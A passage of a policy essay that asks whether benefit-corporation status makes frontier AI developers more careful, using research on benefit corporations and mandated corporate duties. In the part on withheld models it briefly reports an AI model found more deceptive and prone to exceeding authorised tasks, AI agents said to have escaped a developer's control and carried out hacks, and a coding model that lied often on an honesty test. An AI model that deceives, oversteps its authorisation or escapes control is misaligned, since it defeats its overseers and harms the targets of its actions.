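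The group found other weaknesses. An unpublished document from September 2024 apparently defines the safety committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee may review. The committee's part-time members will need their own staff to question a company with thousands of employees. The rule about considering only the mission does not expressly cover lobbying. The nonprofit can stop a launch, but it also stands to receive extra shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to allow the launch.

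Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, so the episode is weak evidence of control.

*The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a 2026 paper by Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA whose abstract appears on LexBlog, makes a more theoretical criticism. Goldblatt accepts that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but argues that it "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the PBC for profit-making businesses that add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with the purpose and used the form to make room for profit. In Goldblatt's view, rules meant to protect directors who give up profit for the mission therefore protect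 directors who give up some of the mission for profit. Exculpation covers the decisions that most need policing, and the mission is too diffuse for anyone to judge how directors balance it against profit.

The attorneys general's conditions address part of this criticism. OpenAI's directors should not be able to defend a hurried launch as a lawful balance between safety and profit, because the charter forbids them to consider profit in that decision. The criticism is stronger where no decision reaches the safety committee. Goldblatt points to steady commercial pressure, government compulsion and executives who act alone. If the company moves a few researchers from safety to products every month, a committee that can halt a launch has little opportunity to object.

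Goldblatt also compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026, and concludes that the leaders' convictions mattered more than corporate form. Goldblatt still sees some use for structure, because it can make a failure visible and attach consequences to it, which gives outsiders a chance to respond.

Only some of these objections apply to a general mandate. Alphabet and Meta would add a public purpose to a profit-making business, which is how Delaware meant companies to use the form. But their directors would have the same protection from damages, and a mission as broad as OpenAI's would be just as hard to test.

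### Other routes to enforcement

A stated mission can also matter under laws that apply whether or not a company is a PBC. Securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them about important facts. If a listed developer told investors that it ran a particular safety test on every model, and it did not, those who lost money when the truth came out might have a claim, and they would not need to meet the threshold in section 367. But investors in Alphabet, which is not a PBC, have the same right, and any damages would go to investors rather than to people harmed by the model.

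Promises to benefit humanity are usually too vague to support such a claim, and companies also protect themselves by disclosing risks. Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. An investor would have difficulty arguing later that the company had called advanced AI harmless. A general warning would be a much weaker defense if the company had made a false statement about a specific test.

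Customers can sue over deceptive marketing, and some have sued Anthropic. A proposed class action from June 2026 alleges that subscriptions advertised as offering five and 20 times the usage of cheaper plans provide far less, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. The complaint is about usage limits, not the company's mission, but a customer might have a similar case over an equally precise claim about safety.

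A contract can also protect a mission if someone outside the company has the right to enforce it. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the deal gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted 25 years, Variant reports. Then Unilever moved the business into a new company, Magnum, which decided the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them. The dispute went to federal court in New York. OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to escape in one respect, because the company cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent.

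## Studies of benefit corporations and compulsory duties in other industries

Courts have decided very little about what a PBC's directors owe the public. But thousands of companies outside AI have adopted some version of the form since 2010, and researchers have studied how they have used it. Most of this research covers companies that chose the form. A smaller body of work covers duties that legislators imposed on companies, which more closely resemble a PBC mandate.

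### The missing reports

Most states' benefit corporation laws require the companies to publish reports. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Each had to post a report on its website or, if it had no website, give a copy to anyone who asked. By July 2014, 23 of the companies had dissolved, merged or become inactive. Of the 100 still active, eight had a report. Murray had expected 30% to 60% to have one.

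Murray searched every page of the 76 websites and tried to contact the other 24 companies, all within one week, so that managers would not hear about the study and rush to write reports. Two of the 24 replied, and both said they had no report. Excluding the 22 that did not reply raises the reporting rate only to about 10%.

Later counts found little improvement in reporting. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) cites one researcher who found a report on the website of only one of 697 Nevada benefit corporations, and another who found that most compliance rates were still well below 20%. Researchers cannot make the same count for Delaware PBCs, which are allowed to send their reports only to shareholders.

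Some of these companies knew little about the duties they had taken on. One manager told Murray that her company had not written a report because it was still "in pilot mode without revenue", although the law does not exempt such companies. In New Hampshire, founders must state on the incorporation form whether their company is a benefit corporation, and some give the wrong answer. NHBR's *B Corp’s paperwork puzzle* describes a maker of tabletop games that became a benefit corporation by accident, even though an attorney had filed its papers.

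These percentages are a poor guide to whether a frontier developer would publish its report, because OpenAI and Anthropic have lawyers who would not overlook a filing. The percentages are better evidence of how companies treat a duty that nobody enforces. Most states set no specific penalty for a missing report, and customers have no standing to complain about one. Companies widely ignored the duty, even though most of them had taken it on voluntarily.

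A published report may also leave out what outsiders most want to know. Kickstarter, a PBC that runs a crowdfunding site for creative projects, reports on its environmental impact and gives 5% of its profits to charity. It also opposed its employees' attempt to unionize and allegedly fired two of the organizers, before the staff voted 46 to 37 for the union. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask how anyone should weigh the charity against the treatment of employees. An AI developer's report could be equally hard to judge if it described medical research at length and a rushed release briefly.

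### What companies promised in their charters

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon also read the charters of the three Delaware PBCs that were then publicly traded and ten of the largest that had raised venture capital. Among the 13, they found only one public benefit that an outsider could measure. Lemonade, an insurer, promised to use technology and social impact to become "the world's most loved insurance company", but did not specify whose opinion would count.

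The exception was MPower Financing, the student lender in the July 2026 Delaware case. Its charter named lending to students from low-income backgrounds, and anyone with access to its loan records could check whether it did so. MPower could make this promise easily because it already lent to students.

Thirteen charters are a small sample, and Fisch and Davidoff Solomon do not present them as typical. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, collected 359 charters to compare publicly traded PBCs with ordinary corporations of similar size from the same state. The sample included all 19 PBCs that had ever been publicly traded, except shell companies formed to buy other businesses. Some of the PBCs had added several provisions to strengthen their commitment, some had added none, and most fell in between.

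PBCs with more experienced law firms were more likely to have such provisions. Dammann therefore suspects that some weak charters result from lawyers' inexperience, and advises legislators to hold off on stricter rules while practice develops. This argument is less persuasive for frontier developers, which can hire any law firm, so a weak charter at one of them is probably deliberate.

Neither study measured how companies' conduct changed when they became PBCs. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon give some examples of conduct, but these are hard to interpret. They note that Lemonade gave away $631,000 in 2019, or 1% of its revenue, and compare this with a survey in which 300 of the largest US companies gave about 1% of their pretax profits. Lemonade had no profits, so it was more generous than the comparison suggests, but it is unclear whether its legal form was the reason.

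In April 2020 Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, and the law professor Dorothy Lund suggested that governments could require large companies receiving pandemic aid to become public benefit corporations. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon answered that advocates of such mandates were probably overstating the effect. They saw no reason for a company to operate differently if its shareholders were not themselves committed to a social purpose. Nobody had tried such a mandate, so they based this prediction on the structure of the law, but little in the charters contradicts it.

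### Reinforcement and enforcement

Michael Dorff accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks the form is valuable. In *A Strong First Step*, a 2025 reply to critics of his book on PBCs, he calls the statutes imperfect tools for enforcing a social purpose but excellent tools for reinforcing one. He argues that a board that takes its duty seriously will examine the harm to society from each decision, and that writing the report leads it to review its past decisions regularly. The form also helps a company attract employees, investors and customers who share its purpose and may object if it strays from it.

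Dorff adds an argument that could apply even to companies that never wanted to be benefit corporations. Like Hart and Zingales, he thinks directors' belief that they must maximize profits affects what they do. He writes that lawyers still cite this rule when they advise boards, so changing it would change their advice, and that boards tie executives' pay to the share price partly because they believe they are legally expected to. If he is right, converting Alphabet or Meta might slowly change how their directors understood their jobs, even if nobody ever sued them.

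Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, agrees that the statutes are better at reinforcing a commitment to public benefit than at enforcing one, but considers this reinforcement much less useful. Joo argues that directors would favor profit whatever their lawyers told them, because a high share price raises their pay, improves their reputations and protects their jobs. Joo also argues that ordinary corporate law already allows generosity, citing Occidental Petroleum, whose board decided to build a $50 million museum for its chief executive's art collection and pledged another $35 million to run it. Delaware's courts accepted this because the museum might earn the company goodwill.

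Joo also uses Patagonia to question how much the benefit corporation form affects a company's conduct, though one company cannot settle the argument. Patagonia made its most famous commitment, to give 1% of its annual net revenue to environmental groups, in 1985, decades before benefit corporations existed. In June 2024, although its charter committed it to a supportive working environment, it gave 90 customer service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to another city and leaving. The workers had no standing to enforce the charter.

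Dorff and Joo disagree mainly about whether law or money shapes a board's habits, and a mandate would test this. Joo objects that the reinforcement Dorff describes reaches only companies that choose to be benefit corporations. A mandate would meet this objection by covering every frontier developer, but the reinforcement also depends on a company's sincere commitment to its purpose, which legislators cannot create.

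In *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, McDonnell argues that the form should help founders show that they would give up some profit for a mission, but that weak enforcement makes this commitment unconvincing. He would accept far fewer benefit corporations in exchange for stricter rules, and he wants to deter founders who care only about profit. A mandate that kept the present rules would instead require those founders' companies to become benefit corporations.

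### Companies that gave up

Evidence about companies outside AI that abandoned the benefit corporation form is mostly anecdotal. Researchers have paid more attention to whether benefit corporations survive. *Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed California companies formed in 2012 and 2013 through 2025 and found that benefit corporations survived at slightly lower rates than conventional startups. This small gap could easily reflect the kinds of businesses that idealistic founders start.

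Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp and planned to become a PBC. In the third quarter of 2016 it lost $2.5 million on revenue of $88 million, and investors grew impatient. An activist investment firm bought shares and obtained a board seat. The board replaced the chief executive and laid off 8% of the staff, and the company later gave up both its certification and its plan to convert.

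Fisch and Davidoff Solomon go too far in treating Etsy as evidence that markets can overpower a PBC, because Etsy's directors never had a PBC's legal duty to cite. If a mandate had already made Etsy a PBC, the company could not have dropped that status. But its investors could still have demanded a new chief executive and lower costs, and the board could have defended both as necessary to keep the marketplace operating.

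Ben & Jerry's, which was not a benefit corporation when Unilever bought it, illustrates a slower retreat from a commitment. It had committed to giving 7.5% of its pretax profits to its charitable foundation. In 2015 Unilever gave the foundation $2.8 million, or about half a percent of the brand's revenue. That would match the old commitment if pretax profit were about 7% of revenue. If the brand was more profitable than that, the foundation received less than it would have under the commitment. Because the commitment specified a percentage, anyone with the brand's accounts could check whether the donation met it.

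### Why volunteers are a poor guide to a mandate

Nearly every company in these studies chose to become a benefit corporation, so the results are hard to apply to companies that would be forced to. If a study found that benefit corporations treated their workers unusually well, the legal form might be the cause, or founders who would have treated workers well anyway might have been more likely to choose it. In the second case, requiring Meta to adopt the form might not change how it treats its workers.

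*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) provides good evidence of this sorting. The paper identifies every PBC registered in Delaware through the end of 2024, more than 6,000 in all, or about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. Among startups, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years of their founding, compared with 5.6% of Delaware startups generally. Investors also don't seem to resist the form once they have a say. Among companies that both converted to PBCs and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, when the investors could usually have vetoed the change.

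Supporters of a mandate can fairly cite these figures against the claim that the form deters investors. But Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of the difference to the investors' own values. Funds with stated social aims were more likely to back PBCs. When states limited how far public pension funds could consider such aims, both venture investment in local PBCs and the number of new ones fell. Neither pattern would be expected if the form simply made companies better investments. The form seems to help like-minded founders and investors find each other, which it could not do if every company had it.

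Selection weakens the evidence from good results more than the evidence from bad ones. Volunteers should be keener on a public duty than companies that had no choice, so good results among volunteers probably overstate what a mandate would achieve. But if companies that wanted the legal form chose vague purposes and skipped their reports, companies that did not want it will probably do no better without a regulator to make them. The New Hampshire companies that filled in the paperwork wrongly are the closest example here of unwilling benefit corporations, and they give little reason to expect better.

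The comparison could still make a mandate look less effective than it would be. A startup with three employees may neglect its report because nobody has time to write it, but journalists, investors and officials would immediately notice a missing report from a frontier developer.

### Rules that let or make directors consider others

Legislators have imposed wider duties on companies before, but none of their rules exactly matches a PBC mandate. The French form in the table is voluntary but subject to outside checks.

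| Rule | Companies covered | What the rule asks | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US constituency statutes | All corporations formed in the state | Directors may consider people other than shareholders | None |
| Section 172, UK Companies Act 2006 | All UK companies | Directors must have regard to employees, customers, the community and others | A shareholder suit, with a court's permission |
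| Section 135, India's Companies Act 2013 | Companies above a size or profit threshold | Spend 2% of average profit on social projects | Government penalties, since 2021 |
| France's *société à mission* | Companies that choose it | Pursue the social and environmental objectives in the company's articles | An independent verifier |

More than 30 US states have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, suppliers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Many date from the hostile takeovers of the 1980s and early 1990s. Delaware has none, and according to Dorff, courts in other states rarely apply them outside takeovers. The statutes do not require directors to consider these groups, but they are a useful comparison because in practice Delaware's PBC law also mostly permits this rather than requiring it.

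To see how directors used this permission, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined the terms of more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states with constituency statutes. Employees and communities had a lot to lose, because private equity buyers often cut costs. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but they rarely negotiated protections for anyone else, and the few they obtained were mostly cosmetic.

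Directors who were legally free to accept a lower price for other people's benefit almost never did. If an AI developer were sold, a PBC's duty to consider those people might create a record that would embarrass directors who ignored them, but the sales study gives little reason to expect the duty to do more than that.

Research on broader effects is mixed. Joo cites a 2022 working paper by Aswani and colleagues, who found that companies in states with constituency statutes gave shareholders' concerns less priority without giving more attention to anyone else's. Chen and Mezzanotti cite work by Bennett, Stulz and Wang, who found that when Nevada weakened shareholder primacy, the affected public companies had worse governance and invested less. These findings support the old objection that directors who must answer to everyone are not effectively accountable to anyone.

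*The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) is more favorable. It compared companies in states that had adopted constituency statutes with companies elsewhere, and found that the statutes led to more patents and more citations per patent. Directors who worry less about next quarter's earnings may be more willing to pay for research. An AI developer might use the same freedom to do safety research or to build more powerful models sooner.

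Section 172 is stronger on paper because it is a duty. Since 2007, directors of every UK company have had to act in the way they think most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must have regard to other matters, including employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. Shareholders' benefit remains the goal, so the duty is narrower than a PBC's. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, a UK board could not openly give up $400 million of its shareholders' money purely to protect strangers.

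Section 172's effect on companies' conduct is difficult to measure because Parliament applied it to every company at once, which left no comparison group. Its effect on reporting is easier to see. For financial years beginning in 2019 or later, large companies have had to publish a statement explaining how their directors had regard to the matters listed in section 172. These statements don't show whether the duty changed a board's decisions, because a board can write a full statement about a decision it would have made anyway.

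English courts have also been reluctant to enforce the duty. In 2023 the environmental charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. Mr Justice Trower refused, holding that the law left directors to weigh competing considerations and that a court was poorly equipped to do it for them. He also inferred from the tiny shareholding that the charity was really pursuing its own policy agenda, which counted against it. An AI safety foundation that bought a few shares to sue a UK developer could expect the same suspicion.

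### India's 2% rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act, which took effect in April 2014, requires some companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on projects in areas such as education, health and the environment. It covers any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees (about $80 million at the time), a turnover of at least 10 billion rupees or a net profit of at least 50 million rupees. At first, a company that spent less than required only had to explain why. Since 2021, it has had to pay the unspent money into a government-approved fund or, for a continuing project, a special account, and it faces a fine if it does not.

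This rule changed spending even while companies could still explain why they had not complied instead of spending the money. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) compared companies that met the thresholds with companies that did not, before and after the law took effect. Companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, but large companies that had been spending more than 2% reduced theirs.

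One explanation Dharmapala and Khanna consider for the cuts is that giving lost its value as a signal, because customers and employees could no longer tell which companies gave willingly. If legislators set a minimum for AI developers, whether in money or in months of testing, the most careful developer might likewise cut its efforts back toward that minimum. A duty with no numerical minimum carries less of this risk, but it gives the least careful developer no definite standard to meet.

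*Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) estimates that the Indian law reduced share prices by an average of 4.1% at the companies it forced to spend. The study compared how share prices moved around the events that led to the law, using similar companies on either side of its thresholds. The estimated drop is larger than the direct cost, since giving up 2% of pretax profit every year should reduce a company's value by only 2% or 3%. Investors may have feared that the government would require more spending later, or the estimate may be somewhat high. The law did not hurt the share prices of companies that advertised heavily, perhaps because they could publicize their good works.

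Both studies measured money, and a company can meet a spending target without reducing the harm its own business does. India's rules generally don't count activities in the normal course of business toward the target. An AI developer under the same rule could comply by building schools, but extra tests of its own models would probably not count. A developer that made no profit might owe nothing, even if its models were dangerous.

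Britain and Romania set numerical financial rules for some companies with a social purpose. Britain's community interest company limits the dividends that investors can receive, and Romanian social enterprises must devote a fixed percentage of profits to their social purpose. Outsiders can check compliance with both rules from a company's accounts. According to Dorff, the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser prefers these two forms to the American ones. But Brakman Reiser concedes that such rules may keep a company from raising enough money to grow, which would be a serious problem for a frontier developer.

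### Outside verification in France

France tried a different remedy for vague promises in 2019, when it created the title *société à mission*, or company with a mission. Any French company can use the title if it writes social and environmental objectives into its articles and sets up a mission committee to monitor its progress. The committee must be separate from the board and include at least one employee. An independent body checks at least every two years whether the company is meeting its objectives. If it is not, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to stop it from using the title.

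Segrestin, Levillain and Hatchuel argue in *Incorporating Purpose* (2025) that the French form changes how a company governs itself, while an American benefit corporation need only evaluate its activity against an outside standard. Delaware does not require its benefit corporations to use such a standard. A French-style committee at an AI developer could ask to see the safety team's findings, and a verifier could report whether the company had run the tests it promised.

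The French company still chooses its own objectives, so a verifier can only hold it to what it was willing to promise. There is little evidence that verification changes what companies do, rather than how they document it. Companies also adopt the form voluntarily, and the penalty for failure is losing the title. A company forced to adopt the form would be happy to lose the title, so legislators who made the form compulsory would need a different penalty.

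Shareholders of Danone, the French food company, voted almost unanimously in June 2020 to make it a *société à mission*. Less than a year later, after investors complained about its financial performance, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Joo gives Faber as an example of a leader who kept his job only as long as profit-seeking investors allowed. Danone's new status did not protect his job, but the company remained a *société à mission* after he left, with the same objectives in its articles.

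## How AI developers with and without the form have behaved

Two frontier developers are PBCs and their main American rivals are not, so comparing their conduct gives the most direct evidence of what a mandate might do. Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in a November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry. OpenAI's record also allows a comparison over time, because it was a nonprofit and then a hybrid that capped investors' profits before it became a PBC.

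Lévesque compares the three companies' structures with their conduct, then looks for ways to hold them to their missions. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary published two weeks before the study, Lévesque wrote that structure alone does not make these companies act on their missions, because the pressure to raise money overrides it. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Lévesque expects stock-market listings to increase the pressure, although they also let activists buy shares and invoke securities law.

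Even three companies could be enough to disprove the claim that the form is necessary or sufficient for a developer to be careful. It is not sufficient if a PBC drops an important safety commitment because of its rivals, and not necessary if an ordinary corporation holds back a dangerous model. But neither case would show how much difference the form makes, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary corporation.

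The companies differ in more than legal form. Alphabet can pay for AI out of its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who drafted the trust, traces it to the "deep commitment" of Anthropic's founders to social good. If Anthropic is more careful than Google, its founders' convictions could explain both the caution and the choice of form.

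The two PBCs, OpenAI and Anthropic, both have governance arrangements beyond the form itself. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic has its trust and a special share for its founders. A mandate alone would give Alphabet or Meta only the balancing duty. The nearest precedent for that is xAI, which was a benefit corporation for about a year.

### xAI's unannounced exit

xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law, not a Delaware PBC. It began as an ordinary company in March 2023 and amended its charter the next month to add the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended the charter again and gave up the status. These dates come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of powerful AI, which cites a post by the legal advocacy group LASST. xAI did not announce the change, and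 the public learned of it only in August 2025, 15 months later.

xAI had meanwhile joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In November 2024 it told the court that it was a Nevada benefit corporation, and it was still saying so in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one.

xAI is a strong example for supporters of a mandate, which would have prevented the company from dropping its public benefit status while it remained a frontier developer.

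It is much harder to tell whether the status ever affected what xAI did. The company began offering its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, while it was a benefit corporation, and kept releasing models after it gave up the status. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained that Nevada law required xAI to publish a yearly report on its public impact. If investors or journalists had relied on those reports, they would probably have noticed much sooner that xAI no longer had to write them.

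### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and disclosure. Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These scores earned Anthropic a C+ and the other two a C. Meta was fourth. xAI was seventh with a score of 0.65, an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

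This ranking is only weak evidence for the form, although the two PBCs lead and the company that gave up the status is near the bottom. The gap between the two PBCs, 0.38 points, is wider than the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without changing its legal form. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but giving up the status does not explain the fall, because xAI was already an ordinary company when it ranked fourth. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers, which any developer could do.

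The index may also give credit for the form itself. The institute collects information on each company's legal structure, and in earlier notes it described Anthropic's as "finetuned" to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind. If the reviewers reward a developer for its structure, its high score partly measures that structure and cannot show that the structure made it safer. The grades also rest on public documents and information from the companies, which favors developers that disclose a lot. eWeek cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

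The reviewers pointed out that both PBCs and ordinary corporations retreated from earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all did so between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether this is bad for the public.

### Commitments the developers weakened

The reviewers also said that the same four companies had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit in Washington, similarly writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments over the past two years. The paper does not list the cases, but Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*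 describes several that the watchdog group The Midas Project has documented.

Anthropic's record is the most instructive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready in time. Gallagher considers this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published risk reports, outside reviewers and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

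Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying that it put heavy pressure on the company to find that its models were not dangerous, because finding that one had crossed a danger threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

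Anthropic also argued in the new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage in which Anthropic appeals to the public benefit as a reason not to pause alone. Anthropic may well be right, and the earlier numerical example of a race with a less careful rival gave the same result. But this is the closest any of these companies came to citing a public duty, and Anthropic did so to explain why it would give up a promise of restraint.

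OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under its own safety framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

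Google, an ordinary corporation, faced a similar complaint the same month. It upgraded a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult puzzle test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the upgrade, and later said Google had done additional tests. A week afterward, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the upgraded mode had been running on that model all along.

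xAI did something cruder in August 2025, by which time it was an ordinary company. It published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models.

These accounts come from a critic of the companies, and OpenAI and Google dispute the criticism of them. Counting weakened commitments is also unfair to Anthropic, because a developer that never promised to pause can't be counted as weakening that promise. Even so, the cases show that a PBC's directors will not always keep a burdensome commitment when rivals do not. Google's case also suggests that Lévesque's explanation is incomplete. Alphabet needs investors' money less than the two PBCs do, so fear of falling behind may matter as much as the need for capital.

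Anthropic also responded to regulation much as one would expect an ordinary company to. SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Gallagher reports that Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. Anthropic's detailed commitments therefore stayed voluntary, and it could drop the promise to pause without breaking the law. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 proposal for federal rules, Americans for Responsible Innovation complains more generally that developers can revise their own commitments "at will".

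### Models held back

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up revenue, so decisions to withhold are a better test than the wording of policies. The best example from a PBC is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

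Supporters of the form can reasonably cite this as a PBC giving up a launch for safety, but Jain's reason was the company's test standards, not its legal duty to balance interests. An ordinary corporation's board could have made the same decision for shareholders' sake, because few businesses want to pay for a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

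OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks that summer after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control had carried out hacks. A security failure that serious would give any company a reason to stop and add controls.

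In other cases the US government asked for the delay. It told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared what they could do in cyberattacks. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed its capabilities, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes these interventions as a de facto licensing scheme. Both PBCs restricted their models at the government's request, so the restrictions are not evidence of how their legal form affects their behavior.

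Google has also limited access to a model. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users in October 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The restriction may have been for safety, but companies also give favored customers early access for commercial reasons.

Federal review makes every release decision since June 2026 harder to interpret. The government has not published its rules, and Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer might delay a model because its board is worried, because officials have objected, or because it expects them to object. Outsiders often cannot tell which, so they cannot compare how cautious PBCs and ordinary corporations are without government pressure.

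Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic often decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). So a duty that binds directors may have little influence on a release that executives approve.

The duty might still influence decisions out of public view, because directors could cite it in private and companies seldom publish their minutes. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well these companies are governed, because they do not have to make much public. Neither a cautious decision nor the lack of any public reference to the form is therefore enough to tell whether the form had any influence.

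OpenAI's record before it became a PBC is not a clear contrast either. Its nonprofit board, which had no duty to shareholders, fired Altman in 2023. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the decision.

### Spending on safety

Safety spending would be another useful measure, but comparable figures are hard to find. Developers can count the same work as safety or as product development. Stopping a model from deceiving its users, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Two companies with identical teams could therefore report very different safety budgets.

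In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share. OpenAI was not yet a public benefit corporation, but its nonprofit controlled the company, and nobody outside the company had a practical way to enforce the promise.

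The largest sums disclosed are for charity. The Future of Life Institute notes that the OpenAI Foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, without saying how much will go to each. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That stake was worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Some of this money may pay for safety research, but the figures don't show how much either company spends on testing its own models, and an ordinary corporation could make the same gifts.

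Better figures would probably require a disclosure rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers tell the government every quarter how much computing power they devote to research that AI systems carry out on their own. Safety and evaluation would be one category of this research, and the only one for which developers had to publish a summary. The reports would measure only part of developers' safety work, but they would all report it on the same terms, whatever their legal form.

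### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 gave the company, a PBC, a chance to tell investors plainly what its mission might cost them. On the cover, Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" and describes its balancing duty. An ordinary company can also state its ideals in a prospectus. Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding.

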